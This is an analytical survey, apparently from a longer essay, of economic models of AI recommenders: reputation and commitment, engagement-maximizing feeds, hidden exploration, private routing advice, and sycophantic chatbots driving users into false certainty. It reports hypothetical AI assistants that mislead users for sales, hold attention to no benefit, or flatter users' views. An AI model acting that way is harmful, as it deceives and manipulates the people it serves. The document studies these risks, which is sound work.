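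Suppose everyone can see the full record. A false recommendation gains the assistant one sale, so a bad review deters this only if it makes the assistant lose at least one sale's worth of future business. Customers can impose this loss by ignoring its advice for a while. But then false recommendations earn the assistant nothing on balance, even if it makes them for only 3/7 of unsuitable plans. It profits only from suitable plans, so its average payoff with perfectly accurate reviews is 0.3, half of what commitment would give it. If reviews are right 90 percent of the time, its payoff falls to 0.27, because customers also punish it for undeserved bad reviews.

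Best and Quigley prove that, with a full record, a patient sender matches the payoff it would get under commitment only if feedback is perfect and the best committed scheme doesn't randomize. Randomization prevents this because customers cannot tell the false recommendations the scheme allows from those it forbids.

One remedy is for the seller to shake a coin in a cup, look at it before giving advice, and show it to the customer only after she has decided. If the seller may exaggerate only when the coin shows heads, a customer who bought a bad product can check whether he broke the rule. Software could do this by sealing a random number before each recommendation and revealing it after the customer decides. With perfect reviews, the seller gets the same payoff as if he could commit to the rule in advance.

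If reviews are inaccurate, a coarse rating works better than a full record. Best and Quigley propose a "review aggregator" that shows customers only whether the seller's current rating is good or bad. After a large number of reviews, the aggregator counts the bad ones. If there are too many, it gives the seller a bad rating for a fixed period, during which customers ignore him. The seller knows when the next count is due, and he sometimes recommends everything. Customers don't know how close the count is, so they respond to his average honesty. Mistaken reviews largely even out over a long count, so a seller who is honest enough on average almost never fails it. His payoff can therefore get arbitrarily close to the payoff he would get if he could commit. The journal version, *Persuasion for the long run*, finds that coarse statistics can support any communication equilibrium that the sender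 prefers to one-shot cheap talk.

The coarser record can leave users worse off. With a full record and perfect reviews, the only efficient equilibrium is truthful, and the shopper always makes the right choice. Under a rating that permits the 3/7 scheme, she makes the right choice only 70 percent of the time. An aggregator that allowed fewer bad reviews could enforce a more honest scheme, so it matters a lot to users who sets the limit.

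In *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022) study how a sender builds trust and uses it. Users think the sender may be a type that always follows a fixed scheme, and its reputation is the probability they assign to this. After each period, everyone learns the state and can compare it with the message. A sufficiently patient sender that is free to choose its messages can get nearly the payoff it would get under commitment by imitating a fixed type whose scheme is close to the best one. But once its reputation is very high, it lies whenever lying benefits it, and users still follow its advice.

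Suppose the fixed type puts the badge on 20 percent of unsuitable plans, and users buy plans with the badge as long as they expect at most 3/7 of unsuitable plans to carry it. Once users are 71 percent sure that the assistant is of the fixed type, an assistant that is not could put the badge on every plan and they would still buy. If it did this when users were 90 percent sure, the first unsuitable plan with a badge would reduce their confidence to 64 percent, and they would stop buying if it continued to put the badge on every plan.

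A developer could exploit its reputation in this way by releasing a less honest model under a trusted product name. Mathevet and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as anecdotal evidence that firms do this when they are most popular. Their model, like Best and Quigley's, also depends on feedback about whether the advice was right. A shopper soon notices that she never uses her plan, but a patient may never find out whether another drug would have worked better.

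### How people respond to commitment in an experiment

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) tested how 384 New York University undergraduates used commitment. In each round, the computer drew a ball from an urn with two blue balls and one red. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the color correctly, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red.

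Before the draw, the sender chose a signaling scheme, which the receiver could see. In some groups, the sender could secretly revise the scheme after seeing the ball, and the message came from the original scheme with a probability of 20 or 80 percent, depending on the group. In the remaining groups, the sender could not revise the scheme, so the message always came from the original. Senders in half of all the groups could send any message, while the rest could only name the ball's true color or send a neutral message. Participants played 25 rounds with changing partners, and the analysis uses the last ten.

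Fréchette and colleagues measured how informative senders' messages were by correlating the ball's color with the guess a perfect Bayesian would have made from them. A correlation of 0 means the messages were useless for guessing, and 1 means they revealed the color.

| Chance that the original scheme applies | Any message: predicted | Any message: observed | No false colors: predicted | No false colors: observed |
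|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

As predicted, commitment made senders more informative when they could lie and less informative when they could only conceal. Among senders who could lie and whose announced scheme applied 80 percent of the time, the original schemes scored 0.43 and the secret revisions 0.02, so most senders understood the purpose of commitment. Receivers also took commitment into account. Their guesses barely responded to the announced scheme when it applied 20 percent of the time, but responded strongly when it always applied.

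Some senders, however, behaved as if they could not commit. In the 80 percent group that could lie, 30 percent of strategies amounted to announcing "red" whatever the ball's color, in both the original scheme and the revision. This gave receivers no information and earned the sender very little. In the corresponding group without false colors, 33 percent of strategies revealed the color both times, although concealing some red balls in the original scheme would have earned more. Fréchette and colleagues call this "commitment blindness". It helps explain why the two groups with full commitment scored 0.34 and 0.77, even though the theory predicts equal scores. A statistical model that allowed for such senders and for random mistakes reproduced 70 to 80 percent of that gap. Fréchette and colleagues published the final version in *Econometrica* in 2022, with the same main conclusions.

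A developer that trains its assistant to win each sale separately would make the same mistake as these senders. The experiment also gives a practical reason to make false statements harder, since senders with full commitment gave much more information when they could not lie.

### Published behavior rules and outside evaluators

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI introduced its Model Spec in May 2024 and announced a major update in February 2025 in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. According to OpenAI, the document also contains public commitments about the intent behind training and limits on deployment, which outsiders cannot measure directly from a model's behavior. OpenAI wants the document's preamble to help resolve ambiguity about how the rules apply.

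Such a document describes what the developer intends, but a shopper cannot calculate a posterior from it because it doesn't give the probability of each message in each state. When an AI model has to rely on the preamble to settle an unclear case, its advice is also harder to predict from the text. The developer can revise the document too, as OpenAI has done. The document's main value in these models is to support reputation. If a published rule said that an assistant must not favor sponsors, a user who discovered that it did would know that the developer had broken a promise, just as the coin reveals when a seller exaggerated and shouldn't have.

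Outside evaluators can collect evidence that a single user cannot. They can ask an assistant the same question thousands of times, count how often it recommends each product, and change only the sponsor to see whether the advice changes. These tests are a guide to what users will experience only if they use the same model version and instructions that users get, so evaluators have to repeat them whenever either changes. If the developer decides which results to publish, readers are in the position of Arieli and Stewart's receiver and should discount a good result to allow for tests they haven't seen.

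For an assistant that sells products, evaluators would also need to know how the company earns money. Publishing the share of plans with a badge can replace commitment if the commission is the same on every sale. If the company earns more from customers whom the plan doesn't suit, the assistant could move badges from suitable plans to unsuitable ones while the published share stayed at 60 percent.

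## Recommender systems that hold attention or steer many users

The shopping assistant earns money when the user buys, while a video app or news feed earns money, usually from advertising, for as long as she keeps looking. What she decides in the end may not affect that revenue. The app or feed also sends her a stream of messages, and she can leave after any of them.

### Holding one user's attention

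Hébert and Zhong (2022) model such a platform in *Engagement Maximization*. The user values the feed only for information about a decision she has to make. Scrolling takes time she would rather spend on something else, even counting any enjoyment she gets from it. She is rational, knows how the feed works and can stop whenever she likes. The platform knows her preferences exactly and controls everything she sees, but she can absorb information only at a limited rate. The platform maximizes the total information she absorbs, which in practice means keeping her as long as possible.

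Their numerical example can describe a user choosing between two phones. Only one suits her, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Her payoff is 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one, so choosing without information gives her 0 on average. Each unit of time lowers her payoff by 2. Most of the feed is unrelated to phones, but a relevant item occasionally appears, and it points to the right phone with probability p.

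Hébert and Zhong measure her remaining uncertainty by its entropy:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is 0.693 at even odds and zero when she is certain. Because of the limit on what she can absorb, the average wait for a relevant item is at least 0.693 − H(p), so more precise items have to be rarer. If she waits for the first one and follows it, her expected payoff is

(2p − 1) − 2 × (0.693 − H(p))

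The first part is what she gains from a better choice, and the second is the cost of her time.

| Feed | How often a relevant item is right | Average wait | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the user | 73.1% | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Rarer and more precise | 91.6% | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Best for the platform | 92.4% | 0.42 | 0 |

The second feed makes her wait about 3.6 times as long as the first and removes nearly all of her gain, but she still prefers it to leaving. Irrelevant items don't change her beliefs, so after an hour of them she faces the same choice as at the start, and if starting was worthwhile, so is continuing. The platform can therefore make relevant items even rarer, until she gains nothing by waiting.

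Hébert and Zhong prove that this happens in general, as long as learning the truth for certain would take more time than it is worth. The user stays only if what she expects to learn is worth at least the time it takes, and the amount she learns cannot exceed her capacity multiplied by that time. The platform chooses the final beliefs that carry the most information within these two limits, and delivers that information all at once at a random moment. What she expects to learn is then worth exactly the time it takes, so she ends up as well off as if she had never opened the app, even though she can leave at any moment.

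Her final beliefs are also more extreme than she would have chosen. With the feed that is best for her, she would stop at 73 percent confidence, but the platform keeps her until she reaches 92 percent. She would choose the platform's feed herself only if her time cost 0.8 per unit instead of 2. Her confidence is still justified, because she is right 92 percent of the time, so Hébert and Zhong's loose comparison to going down a "rabbit hole" should not be taken to mean that she is misled. The harm in the model is wasted time, and false beliefs would need another explanation.

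The feed may also make the user less certain before the decisive item arrives. If she starts out giving one phone a probability of 30 percent, her belief can swing to 70 percent and back several times, as long as each swing leaves her at least as unsure as she was at the start.

### When the attention result holds

Unlike the shopping assistant, which lost all its sales when it could not commit, an attention-maximizing platform loses nothing without commitment. At every moment, its best feed gives the user only what she would get by leaving, so the platform never has to keep a promise of something better later. Even if it already knows which phone is right for her, it has no reason to depart from the feed, because telling her would end the session. Commitment matters only for some of the feeds that make her less certain along the way. Those feeds leave her with something to gain from staying,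 which the platform would have an incentive to take back.

The limit on what she can absorb is not essential either. Hébert and Zhong also consider a user who can take in any amount at once, and a platform that maximizes the time she spends on it. The platform could tell her immediately which phone to buy, but its best policy is to tell her the whole truth at a random moment, after half a unit of time on average. Her loss from the delay equals the entire value of the answer. This may be the closest case to a chat assistant that has the answer and earns money from a longer conversation.

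If a platform could charge for access to its feed, users would no longer lose time for the sake of advertising. The platform would offer each user the feed that is best for her, since she would pay the most for it. A high price might still leave her with little of the gain.

Restricting the signals can return the gain to the user. If her beliefs can change only gradually and there are only two possible states, the platform can do no better than the feed she would choose herself. She stops as soon as she is 73 percent sure, and no single item can move her beliefs past that point. With three or more states this protection is incomplete, because the platform can hold her attention with distinctions that don't affect her choice. A regulator would probably struggle to enforce such a rule, because it would require measuring how far each item moves each user's beliefs.

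The outcome also depends on what the platform maximizes. Hébert and Zhong apply their model to a teacher and a student who cares only about passing a test. A teacher who maximizes engagement, measured as the total amount learned, teaches only test material, and more of it than the student wants. If the teacher cares only about the rest of the subject, the student gets exactly the test material he would have chosen, plus as much of the rest as he will tolerate. An AI tutor trained on a general measure of engagement could likewise teach only test material.

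The model's least realistic assumption is probably that people open a feed to help them make a decision, since many open it for fun. If the fun is worth more to them than the time, staying benefits them even if they learn nothing, and the result doesn't apply. The model also leaves out feeds that change what users like, and users who later regret their scrolling.

### Recommendations that make users explore

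A platform learns about products from the users who try them. Each user would rather choose what already looks best and let others try the unknown option. If everyone does this, a better product may go undiscovered.

Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, ask what a planner should reveal to users who arrive one after another if the goal is to maximize their total welfare. *Bayesian Exploration* (2016) credits them with starting this line of research and treats each round of the problem as a version of Bayesian persuasion.

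For example, suppose product A is good with probability 0.6 and product B with probability 0.4. A good product is worth 1 and a bad one 0, and quality is the same for everyone. The first user picks A, and the platform learns whether it is good. The second user knows that the platform has learned A's quality but doesn't know the result. If A is bad, the platform recommends B to her. If A is good, it still recommends B with probability y.

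When she sees "B", one of two things has happened:

- A is bad, which has probability 0.4. Following the advice then gains her 0.4.
- A is good and the platform is using her to test B, which has probability 0.6y. Following the advice then costs her 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

Complying is best for her if 0.4 × 0.4 ≥ 0.6y × 0.6, so y can be as high as 4/9. This is the obedience condition again, and exploration works here as the badge did. The platform hides the recommendations that are bad for her among those that are good for her. When y is 4/9, she gets 0.6 on average, the same as if she had picked A without advice, whereas she would have got 0.76 if the platform had told her about A.

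Testing B when A is good is useful only if B might be better than A. If B is worth 2 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, its expected value is still 0.4, so the limit of 4/9 does not change. Under full disclosure, nobody would try B once A turned out to be good, and in a fifth of those cases users would miss a product twice as good.

With recommendations, the second user tries B in 4/9 of these cases, and the third user can try it in all the rest. She is more willing to follow the advice because a recommendation of B may now mean that the second user found B excellent.

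| User | Expected payoff with full disclosure | Expected payoff when the platform explores |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Fourth and later | 0.76 | 0.88 |

By the sixth user, the gains outweigh what the second and third users gave up.

Real platforms have many products and noisy feedback. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) shows how to convert any bandit algorithm (a method for balancing testing options against using the best one so far) into one whose recommendations rational users will follow. The conversion multiplies the algorithm's regret, its total shortfall from always choosing the best option, by only a constant. *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* (Sellke, 2023) calls the principle behind such methods "hidden exploration": the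 platform recommends the best known option so often that it can run any test it likes in the remaining rounds.

Thompson sampling, a widely used algorithm, may not need converting. It recommends each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. Hu, Ngo and colleagues (2022) prove in *Incentivizing Combinatorial Bandit Exploration* that when each choice combines several items, users do best to follow these recommendations once the platform has enough initial samples of each item. The users' prior determines how many samples are enough. Hu and colleagues also design a way to collect these samples that users will be willing to follow.

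New products are the hardest case because the platform at first has few genuine discoveries to hide its tests among. Che and Hörner (2018, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*) find that the best policy is to over-recommend a new product to a fraction of users, which they call "spamming". The platform spams very little just after the release, gradually spams more, and stops once it becomes pessimistic enough about the product. The platform's own research can start this process, as can users who try new products regardless of recommendations.

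### Whether this kind of exploration is acceptable

*Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), a Toulouse School of Economics interview with Hörner, describes the aim as systems that are better for everyone collectively, even if they put more strain on some individuals. In the interview's example, the second and third users bear the strain.

A defender can point out that neither user does worse than she would have without the platform, and that both know the policy. A frequent user will also try some products early and many more late. If she could choose a policy before knowing her place in the queue, she would choose exploration whenever there would be more than a handful of users.

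However, the platform sends the second user to B while knowing that A is good, and she would refuse if she knew it too. The only justification is her consent to the general policy. That seems enough for restaurants and songs, where a bad recommendation does little harm and people come back many times. It is a much weaker justification for a medical assistant, because a patient may face a choice of treatment only once, and clinical researchers ask people for explicit consent before testing anything on them.

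Nobody can tell from a single recommendation why the platform made it. A company could promote a sponsor's product to 4/9 of these users and call it exploration. The two look different over time, because exploration should stop once the platform has learned how good B is, while a sponsor's promotion would continue. An outside evaluator with access to the platform's records could check this, but a user could not.

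### Public and private messages

So far, one user's choice has affected the others only through what the platform learns. On a road, each driver also slows down the others. The designer then has to choose between sending everyone the same message, as a roadside sign does, and sending each person a separate one, as a navigation app does. This choice can make a large difference to the designer's average payoff when there is congestion, but it makes none when users don't affect one another and the payoff is just the number of sales.

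*On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) gives an example with two roads, restated here in minutes. Road 1 takes 20 minutes when empty. Road 2, when empty, takes 24 minutes if there is a problem and 12 if there isn't, and the two cases are equally likely. Congestion on each road adds 10 minutes multiplied by the share of all drivers who take that road.

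| What drivers learn | Share on road 2 when it is slow | Share on road 2 when it is clear | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60% | 24 minutes |
| The state of road 2, announced to all | 30% | 90% | 24 minutes |
| A private recommendation to each driver | 40% | 70% | 23.5 minutes |

The announcement saves no time. When drivers hear that road 2 is clear, they crowd onto it until both roads take 21 minutes, because each driver ignores the delay she causes the others. The average trip would be shortest if only 70 percent of drivers took road 2. Road 2 would then take 19 minutes and road 1 would take 23, so drivers on road 1 would want to switch if they knew road 2 was faster.

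Private messages prevent this. The app sends 60 percent of drivers to road 1 when road 2 is slow and 30 percent when it is clear. A driver told to take road 1 therefore believes with probability 2/3 that road 2 is slow. She expects 25 minutes on either road, so she has no reason to disobey. A driver sent to road 2 expects about 22 minutes there and 24 on road 1.

Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, in *Strategic Information Provision in Routing Games*, prove that with this kind of congestion no public message, vague or precise, reduces average travel time. Average travel time is a linear function of what drivers believe, so the designer's value function is linear and equals its concave envelope. If delays increase with traffic in some other way, a public announcement can make the average trip shorter or longer.

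They also show that private advice can bring about the best possible traffic when the uncertainty about the risky road is large enough compared with the average difference between the roads. In the example, road 2 is 2 minutes faster on average when both are empty. Its time has to vary by at least 6 minutes in each direction, and it just meets that minimum. With less variation, private advice still helps but falls short of the optimum. If the two roads are equally fast on average, any amount of uncertainty is enough. Ambrogio and colleagues find that this last result can fail with three roads.

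The gain of half a minute is only about 2 percent, and it depends on drivers not sharing the app's advice with each other, because anyone who could see many other drivers' apps would soon work out whether road 2 was clear. When Tavafoghi and Teneketzis simulate a second day, the app's advice has somewhat less influence because drivers who took the risky road on the first day have seen its condition. In some cases the app does best to promise full disclosure on the second day, so that nobody has a reason to try the road just to learn about it.

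A navigation app would have far more power if it recorded which drivers ignored its recommendations. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis note that it could stop informing those drivers, and that with patient drivers and a long enough horizon, this threat could enforce any routing. They leave such schemes out, partly because they would require tracking every driver's location. Many navigation apps already have location data, so privacy may be a more lasting objection than the difficulty of tracking.

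Two drivers making the same trip can have different travel times because the app sent them on different roads. Ambrogio and colleagues call the policy fair because every driver has the same chance of getting each recommendation. That defense resembles the one for exploration, and it would fail if the app routinely gave paying subscribers the faster road.

*Congestion Information and Efficiency* reports a laboratory experiment in which giving congestion information to all users was counterproductive in the short run. Once users had adjusted their behavior, informing some or all of them led to more efficient outcomes than informing nobody. A company that tested a new traffic feature for only a week could therefore misjudge its long-run effect.

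### Platforms that learn what users want

The platforms above know their users' preferences and priors. Feng and colleagues consider a video platform that has to learn them, and work out its regret, which is how much worse it does than if it had used the best policy from the start.

Learning is fast because the two possible mistakes have very different consequences. The shopping assistant loses a few sales if it puts the badge on slightly fewer than 3/7 of unsuitable plans, but it loses all of them if it goes slightly above that limit. The algorithm that Feng and colleagues propose is therefore designed to search cautiously and stay within the range where users still follow its advice.

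When the platform knows how users rank the states and has to learn only how strongly they feel about them, regret grows as log log T, where T is the number of users. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm, for a sender who doesn't know the prior, with regret that grows as the square root of T. For a million users, log log T is about 3 and the square root is 1,000, though these figures leave out constant factors, which may be large. Feng and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on log log T growth, even with two states and even if it uses finer ratings than "recommended" and "not recommended".

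The task is harder if the platform doesn't know how users rank the states. One algorithm then keeps the log log T rate, but its regret grows exponentially with the number of states. Another avoids the exponential growth, but its regret grows faster with T.

A platform's ignorance therefore protects users only briefly. While the assistant is below the limit, they gain a little from its badges, and that gain shrinks as the assistant learns. Two assumptions make the learning look easier than it is: all users have the same preferences, and each one thinks only about the present. A returning user could skip some products she would like so that the platform takes her for a more skeptical person and makes its recommendations more reliable.

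### A platform that stands between seller and user

A marketplace such as Amazon or eBay often has more data about a buyer than the seller does, and can decide how much to share with the seller. *Reputation-based Persuasion Platforms* (Arieli, Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2024) studies a platform that uses this power to maximize its buyers' average payoff. The seller knows whether its product is good and commits to a recommendation scheme after learning what the platform reveals about the buyer.

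In one of their examples, half of the products are good, and a user loses 1 if she buys a bad one. A good one is worth 0.1 to the 30 percent of users who are cautious and 0.7 to the rest. Cautious users follow recommendations if the seller recommends at most 10 percent of the bad products, and the limit is 70 percent for the rest.

| What the platform does | Users who buy | Users' average payoff |
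|---|---|---|
| Gives the seller no data on users | 59.5% | 0 |
| Tells the seller each user's type | 76% | 0 |
| Identifies only some of the less cautious users | 59.5% | 0.165 |
| Makes the seller tell everyone the truth | 50% | 0.26 |

Without data, the seller designs its advice for the less cautious majority, and the cautious users ignore it. With full data, it pushes each type as far as that type will still follow its advice. In the third row, the platform identifies some of the less cautious users, 15 percent of all users, and keeps everyone else anonymous. The anonymous group then contains just enough cautious users that the seller designs its advice for them. The less cautious users who stay anonymous get this advice too, and each gains 0.3 on average. The seller is no worse off than it would be without data.

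Arieli and colleagues show that finding the best way to divide users is equivalent to the known problem of segmenting a market for a monopolist who sets prices. An existing algorithm solves it in time proportional to the number of user types. Personal data can thus help users even when it goes to a seller who only wants to sell, if someone on the users' side decides which data to release.

A platform that deals with the same seller repeatedly can also require the seller to be honest. In the second part of the paper, the platform names groups of users whom the seller must not mislead. It learns from reviews or returns whether a product was bad, and expels a seller who breaks the rule. If the seller cares enough about future sales, or has poor enough prospects elsewhere, the platform can require honesty toward all users, as in the last row of the table. If the seller is less patient, the platform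 can protect only some users. In the numerical examples, the users who are easiest to persuade lose protection first, so those still protected are increasingly the cautious ones.

The scheme depends on the platform putting its users first. Arieli and colleagues acknowledge that a real platform may charge sellers fees that rise with their revenue. A platform that cared only about those fees would choose the second row of the table, where sales are highest and users gain nothing.

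## Chat assistants that choose which true facts to mention

The sellers and platforms discussed so far want the user to do something, such as buy a plan or keep scrolling. Chat assistants have another bias, sycophancy, the tendency to confirm what the user has said. It can lead an assistant to give true reasons for buying a paid plan when the user says it looks like good value, and true reasons for skipping the same plan when the user calls it a waste of money.

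Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model how a chatbot that chooses which true facts to mention affects a user over a long conversation. They wanted to explain why some people became highly confident of outlandish beliefs after extended chatbot use. The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 such cases.

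### A bot that agrees with the user

In the model, the user is unsure about a fact with two possible values, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. She starts at even odds, and the truth is that they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, which she draws at random from her current beliefs. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 30 percent of the time.
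2. The bot sees two data points, such as headlines about a new study and about one child's reaction to a flu shot. Each points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the false view with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one data point. With probability π, it gives the report that does most to confirm the opinion she has just voiced. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it accurately.
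4. The user updates her belief with Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues compare two kinds of bot and two kinds of user. A fabricating bot can misstate a data point, so it can always confirm what the user believes. A truthful bot can only choose which of the two real data points to mention. A naive user assumes that the bot is impartial. An informed user knows how the bot picks its reports but not how often it is sycophantic (π). She starts by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely and learns about it as she goes.

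Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. As a rough guide to realistic values, they cite Fanous and colleagues, who measured sycophancy rates of 50 to 70 percent in leading models in 2025. The main outcome of the simulations is the share of conversations in which the user at any point becomes at least 99 percent confident of the false view.

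| User | Bot | How often users become 99 percent confident of the false view |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Fabricating | Rises with π, from close to zero to half of all conversations |
| Naive | Truthful | Also rises with π, but stays lower |
| Informed | Fabricating | Above the rate for an impartial bot when π is 0.1 to 0.5, and declines from 0.6 |
| Informed | Truthful | Rises with π, and is above the rate for an impartial bot from 0.2 |

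The rate for naive users reaches one half because a bot that always fabricates agreement gives reports that don't depend on the truth. The user is then equally likely to become certain of either view, depending on which one she voices first.

Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that makes up reports at random instead of agreeing. It misled naive users too, but significantly less often than the sycophantic bot at every π above zero. Agreement therefore adds harm, because each confirmation makes the user more likely to repeat the view and have it confirmed again.

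### One round with a truthful bot

Suppose the bot is truthful and always sycophantic, and the user has just voiced the false view. The bot can confirm her view unless both data points contradict it. The probability that both contradict it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if she is wrong, and would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if she were right.

| The bot's report | Probability if she is wrong | Probability if she is right | How a naive user changes her odds | How a user who knows the rule changes them |
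|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms her | 0.64 | 0.84 | × 1.5 for her view | × 1.31 for her view |
| Contradicts her | 0.36 | 0.16 | × 1.5 against it | × 2.25 against it |

The naive user thinks she is seeing a randomly chosen data point, so she multiplies or divides her odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A user who knows the rule compares the probabilities in the table instead. She treats a confirmation as weak evidence, because the bot can usually find one, and a contradiction as strong evidence, because it means that neither data point supported her belief.

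If the user is wrong and voices the same view 100 times, she can expect about 64 confirmations and 36 contradictions. From these reports, a naive user would arrive at odds of about 85,000 to 1 in favor of the false view, while a user who knows the rule would arrive at odds of about 130,000 to 1 against it. The informed user even learns more than she would from an impartial bot, because each report from the sycophantic bot carries information about both data points. An impartial bot's 100 reports would typically give her odds of about 3,300 to 1 in favor of the truth.

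In the full model, the opinion a user voices varies with her belief, so many users voice the truth early and the bot then confirms it. Even so, the model implies that about 15 percent of naive users would become 99 percent confident of the false view if they talked to this bot for long enough.

A truthful bot that is sycophantic with probability π confirms a user's false view with probability 0.4 + 0.24π. When π is above 5/12, or about 42 percent, this exceeds one half, and a naive user who keeps voicing the false view tends to become more confident in it. Below that threshold, she tends to recover. For a fabricating bot, the threshold is only 1/6.

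Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, build on this work and find a similar threshold in a model where belief changes continuously. In their simplest case, the log of the user's odds, H, changes at the rate

aH − 2r sinh H

where a is the strength of the feedback from sycophancy and r is the strength of her tendency to return to an undecided state. If a is below 2r, she returns to even odds. If it is above 2r, she settles at a confident belief in whichever view she first leaned toward. For example, with r = 0.5 and a = 2, she ends up about 90 percent sure. Strong enough outside evidence can reverse this. The feedback is the product of the bot's sycophancy and the user's liking for flattery, and Ghosh and colleagues set the second factor close to zero for an informed user. Their model therefore assumes that she is nearly immune, whereas in Chandra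 and colleagues' model this is an open question.

### Whether ideal Bayesians are misled

The naive user applies Bayes' rule correctly but is misspecified, meaning that she has a wrong model of how the AI picks its messages. Her results show how much harm that one false assumption can do. The claim that sycophancy misleads "even ideal Bayesians" therefore depends on the results for the informed user.

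The probability that a user with a correct model becomes certain of something false is limited. Let L be the probability of all the bot's reports so far under the false view, divided by their probability under the true one. Because the user starts at even odds, L is also her current odds on the false view.

1. Suppose the next report has probability p if the truth is right and q if the false view is right. It multiplies L by q/p.
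2. Since the truth is in fact right, that report occurs with probability p. The average multiplier is the sum of p × q/p over all possible reports, which is the sum of the q's, or 1.
3. The average of L across conversations therefore stays at 1, its starting value, however long they last. A quantity that behaves like this is a martingale.
4. Being 99 percent confident of the false view means that L is at least 99. Suppose each user stops as soon as she gets there. If a share s of users do so, they alone contribute at least 99s to the average of L. The average is still no more than 1, so s is at most 1/99, or about 1 percent.

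Her own remarks don't affect the argument, because they depend only on what she has already heard. If she is uncertain about π, p and q are averages over the values she considers possible, so the limit applies to the average rate across her prior on π. The rate can exceed 1/99 at some values of π if it is lower at others.

The simulations are consistent with this. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the charts' axis ends at 1.5 percent for informed users and 60 percent for naive ones. With a fully sycophantic, fabricating bot, the naive user reaches 50 percent, about fifty times the limit. This is possible only because her model of the bot is wrong.

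Some users would become falsely certain even with an impartial bot. A user who correctly believes that the bot is impartial becomes 99 percent confident of the false view only after receiving 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones. The chance of this ever happening is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8 percent. Most of the informed user's false certainties are also errors that would be expected even if people were right 99 percent of the time when they were 99 percent sure.

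Chandra and colleagues' claim holds in a narrower form that still matters. At some levels of sycophancy, informed users become certain of the false view significantly more often than they would with an impartial bot. They argue that even a slight increase is dangerous when a billion people use chatbots. At that scale an impartial bot would also mislead millions of people, so the relevant number is the increase over the impartial bot's rate.

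The 1/99 limit also protects a user only if she had considered the kind of bot she meets a serious possibility. If she gave such bots a probability of only 10 percent, the limit for them rises to about 10 percent. For a naive user, who gives sycophantic bots zero probability, there is no limit. An awareness campaign could therefore help a great deal, provided it gave people a realistic idea of how sycophantic chatbots are.

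The Decoder's headline, *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, is too strong, since the evidence comes from simulations and the effect on informed users is small. The article itself is more careful, noting that the model reduces complex beliefs to a yes-or-no question and that nobody knows how often such spirals happen to real users.

### Why very sycophantic bots mislead informed users less

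A fabricating bot that nearly always agrees is easy to detect because it supports the user's opinion, then supports the opposite opinion when she voices it a few rounds later. She concludes that π is high and gives the reports little weight, so she stays close to even odds and rarely becomes certain of anything false. A moderately sycophantic bot is more dangerous because enough of its reports are accurate for her to keep listening.

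A bot that makes up reports at random is hardest to detect when it does so most of the time. Its errors are unrelated to what the user says, and she gets few accurate reports to compare them with. When π is 0.8 or more, such a bot misleads informed users at least as often as a sycophantic one.

Informed users become certain of the false view more often with truthful bots than with bots that fabricate. Chandra and colleagues suspect the reason is that selecting among true facts leaves fewer statistical traces than fabrication does. The martingale argument suggests another reason. A user can become wrongly certain only if she finds the reports informative enough to become certain at all. Her risk is close to 1/99 when the evidence eventually settles the question, and zero when she learns nothing. A truthful bot always gives her something to learn from, even when it selects. It may therefore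 leave more users certain of both the truth and the false view, but the rate of catastrophic spirals measures only how many become certain of the false view.

### How sycophancy differs from persuasion

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user with the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, since both can be swayed by a strategy they know the other side is using. But the prosecutor in that example always wants a conviction, while the sycophantic bot has no preferred conclusion. It validates each statement the user makes, and any lasting belief that results is a by-product.

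An assistant that earns money from sales gives every shopper reasons to buy, whereas a sycophantic one gives shoppers reasons for whichever choice they already lean toward. Users can test for sycophancy, much as Ghosh and colleagues suggest, by starting separate conversations that lean slightly in opposite directions and checking whether the assistant's evidence shifts to match. An assistant that recommended buying in both conversations would pass this test but might still be serving the seller.

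If a committed sender wanted the user to be 99 percent confident of the false view, its best scheme would work like the badge on 3/7 of unsuitable plans. But here the prior odds are even and the user must reach odds of 99 to 1, so the sender could use its most convincing message in only 1/99 of cases where the view is wrong. A bot trying to deceive an informed user would therefore face the same average limit of 1/99 as one that merely agreed with her.

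Persuasion has a large effect in the shopping example because the user acts when she is only 50 percent sure. The danger from a chatbot also depends on how sure people need to be before they act. If someone would cancel a vaccination at 75 percent confidence, the limit rises from 1/99 to 1/3. Sycophancy doesn't account for all of this risk, since an impartial bot would also lead nearly 30 percent of users past 75 percent confidence at some point.

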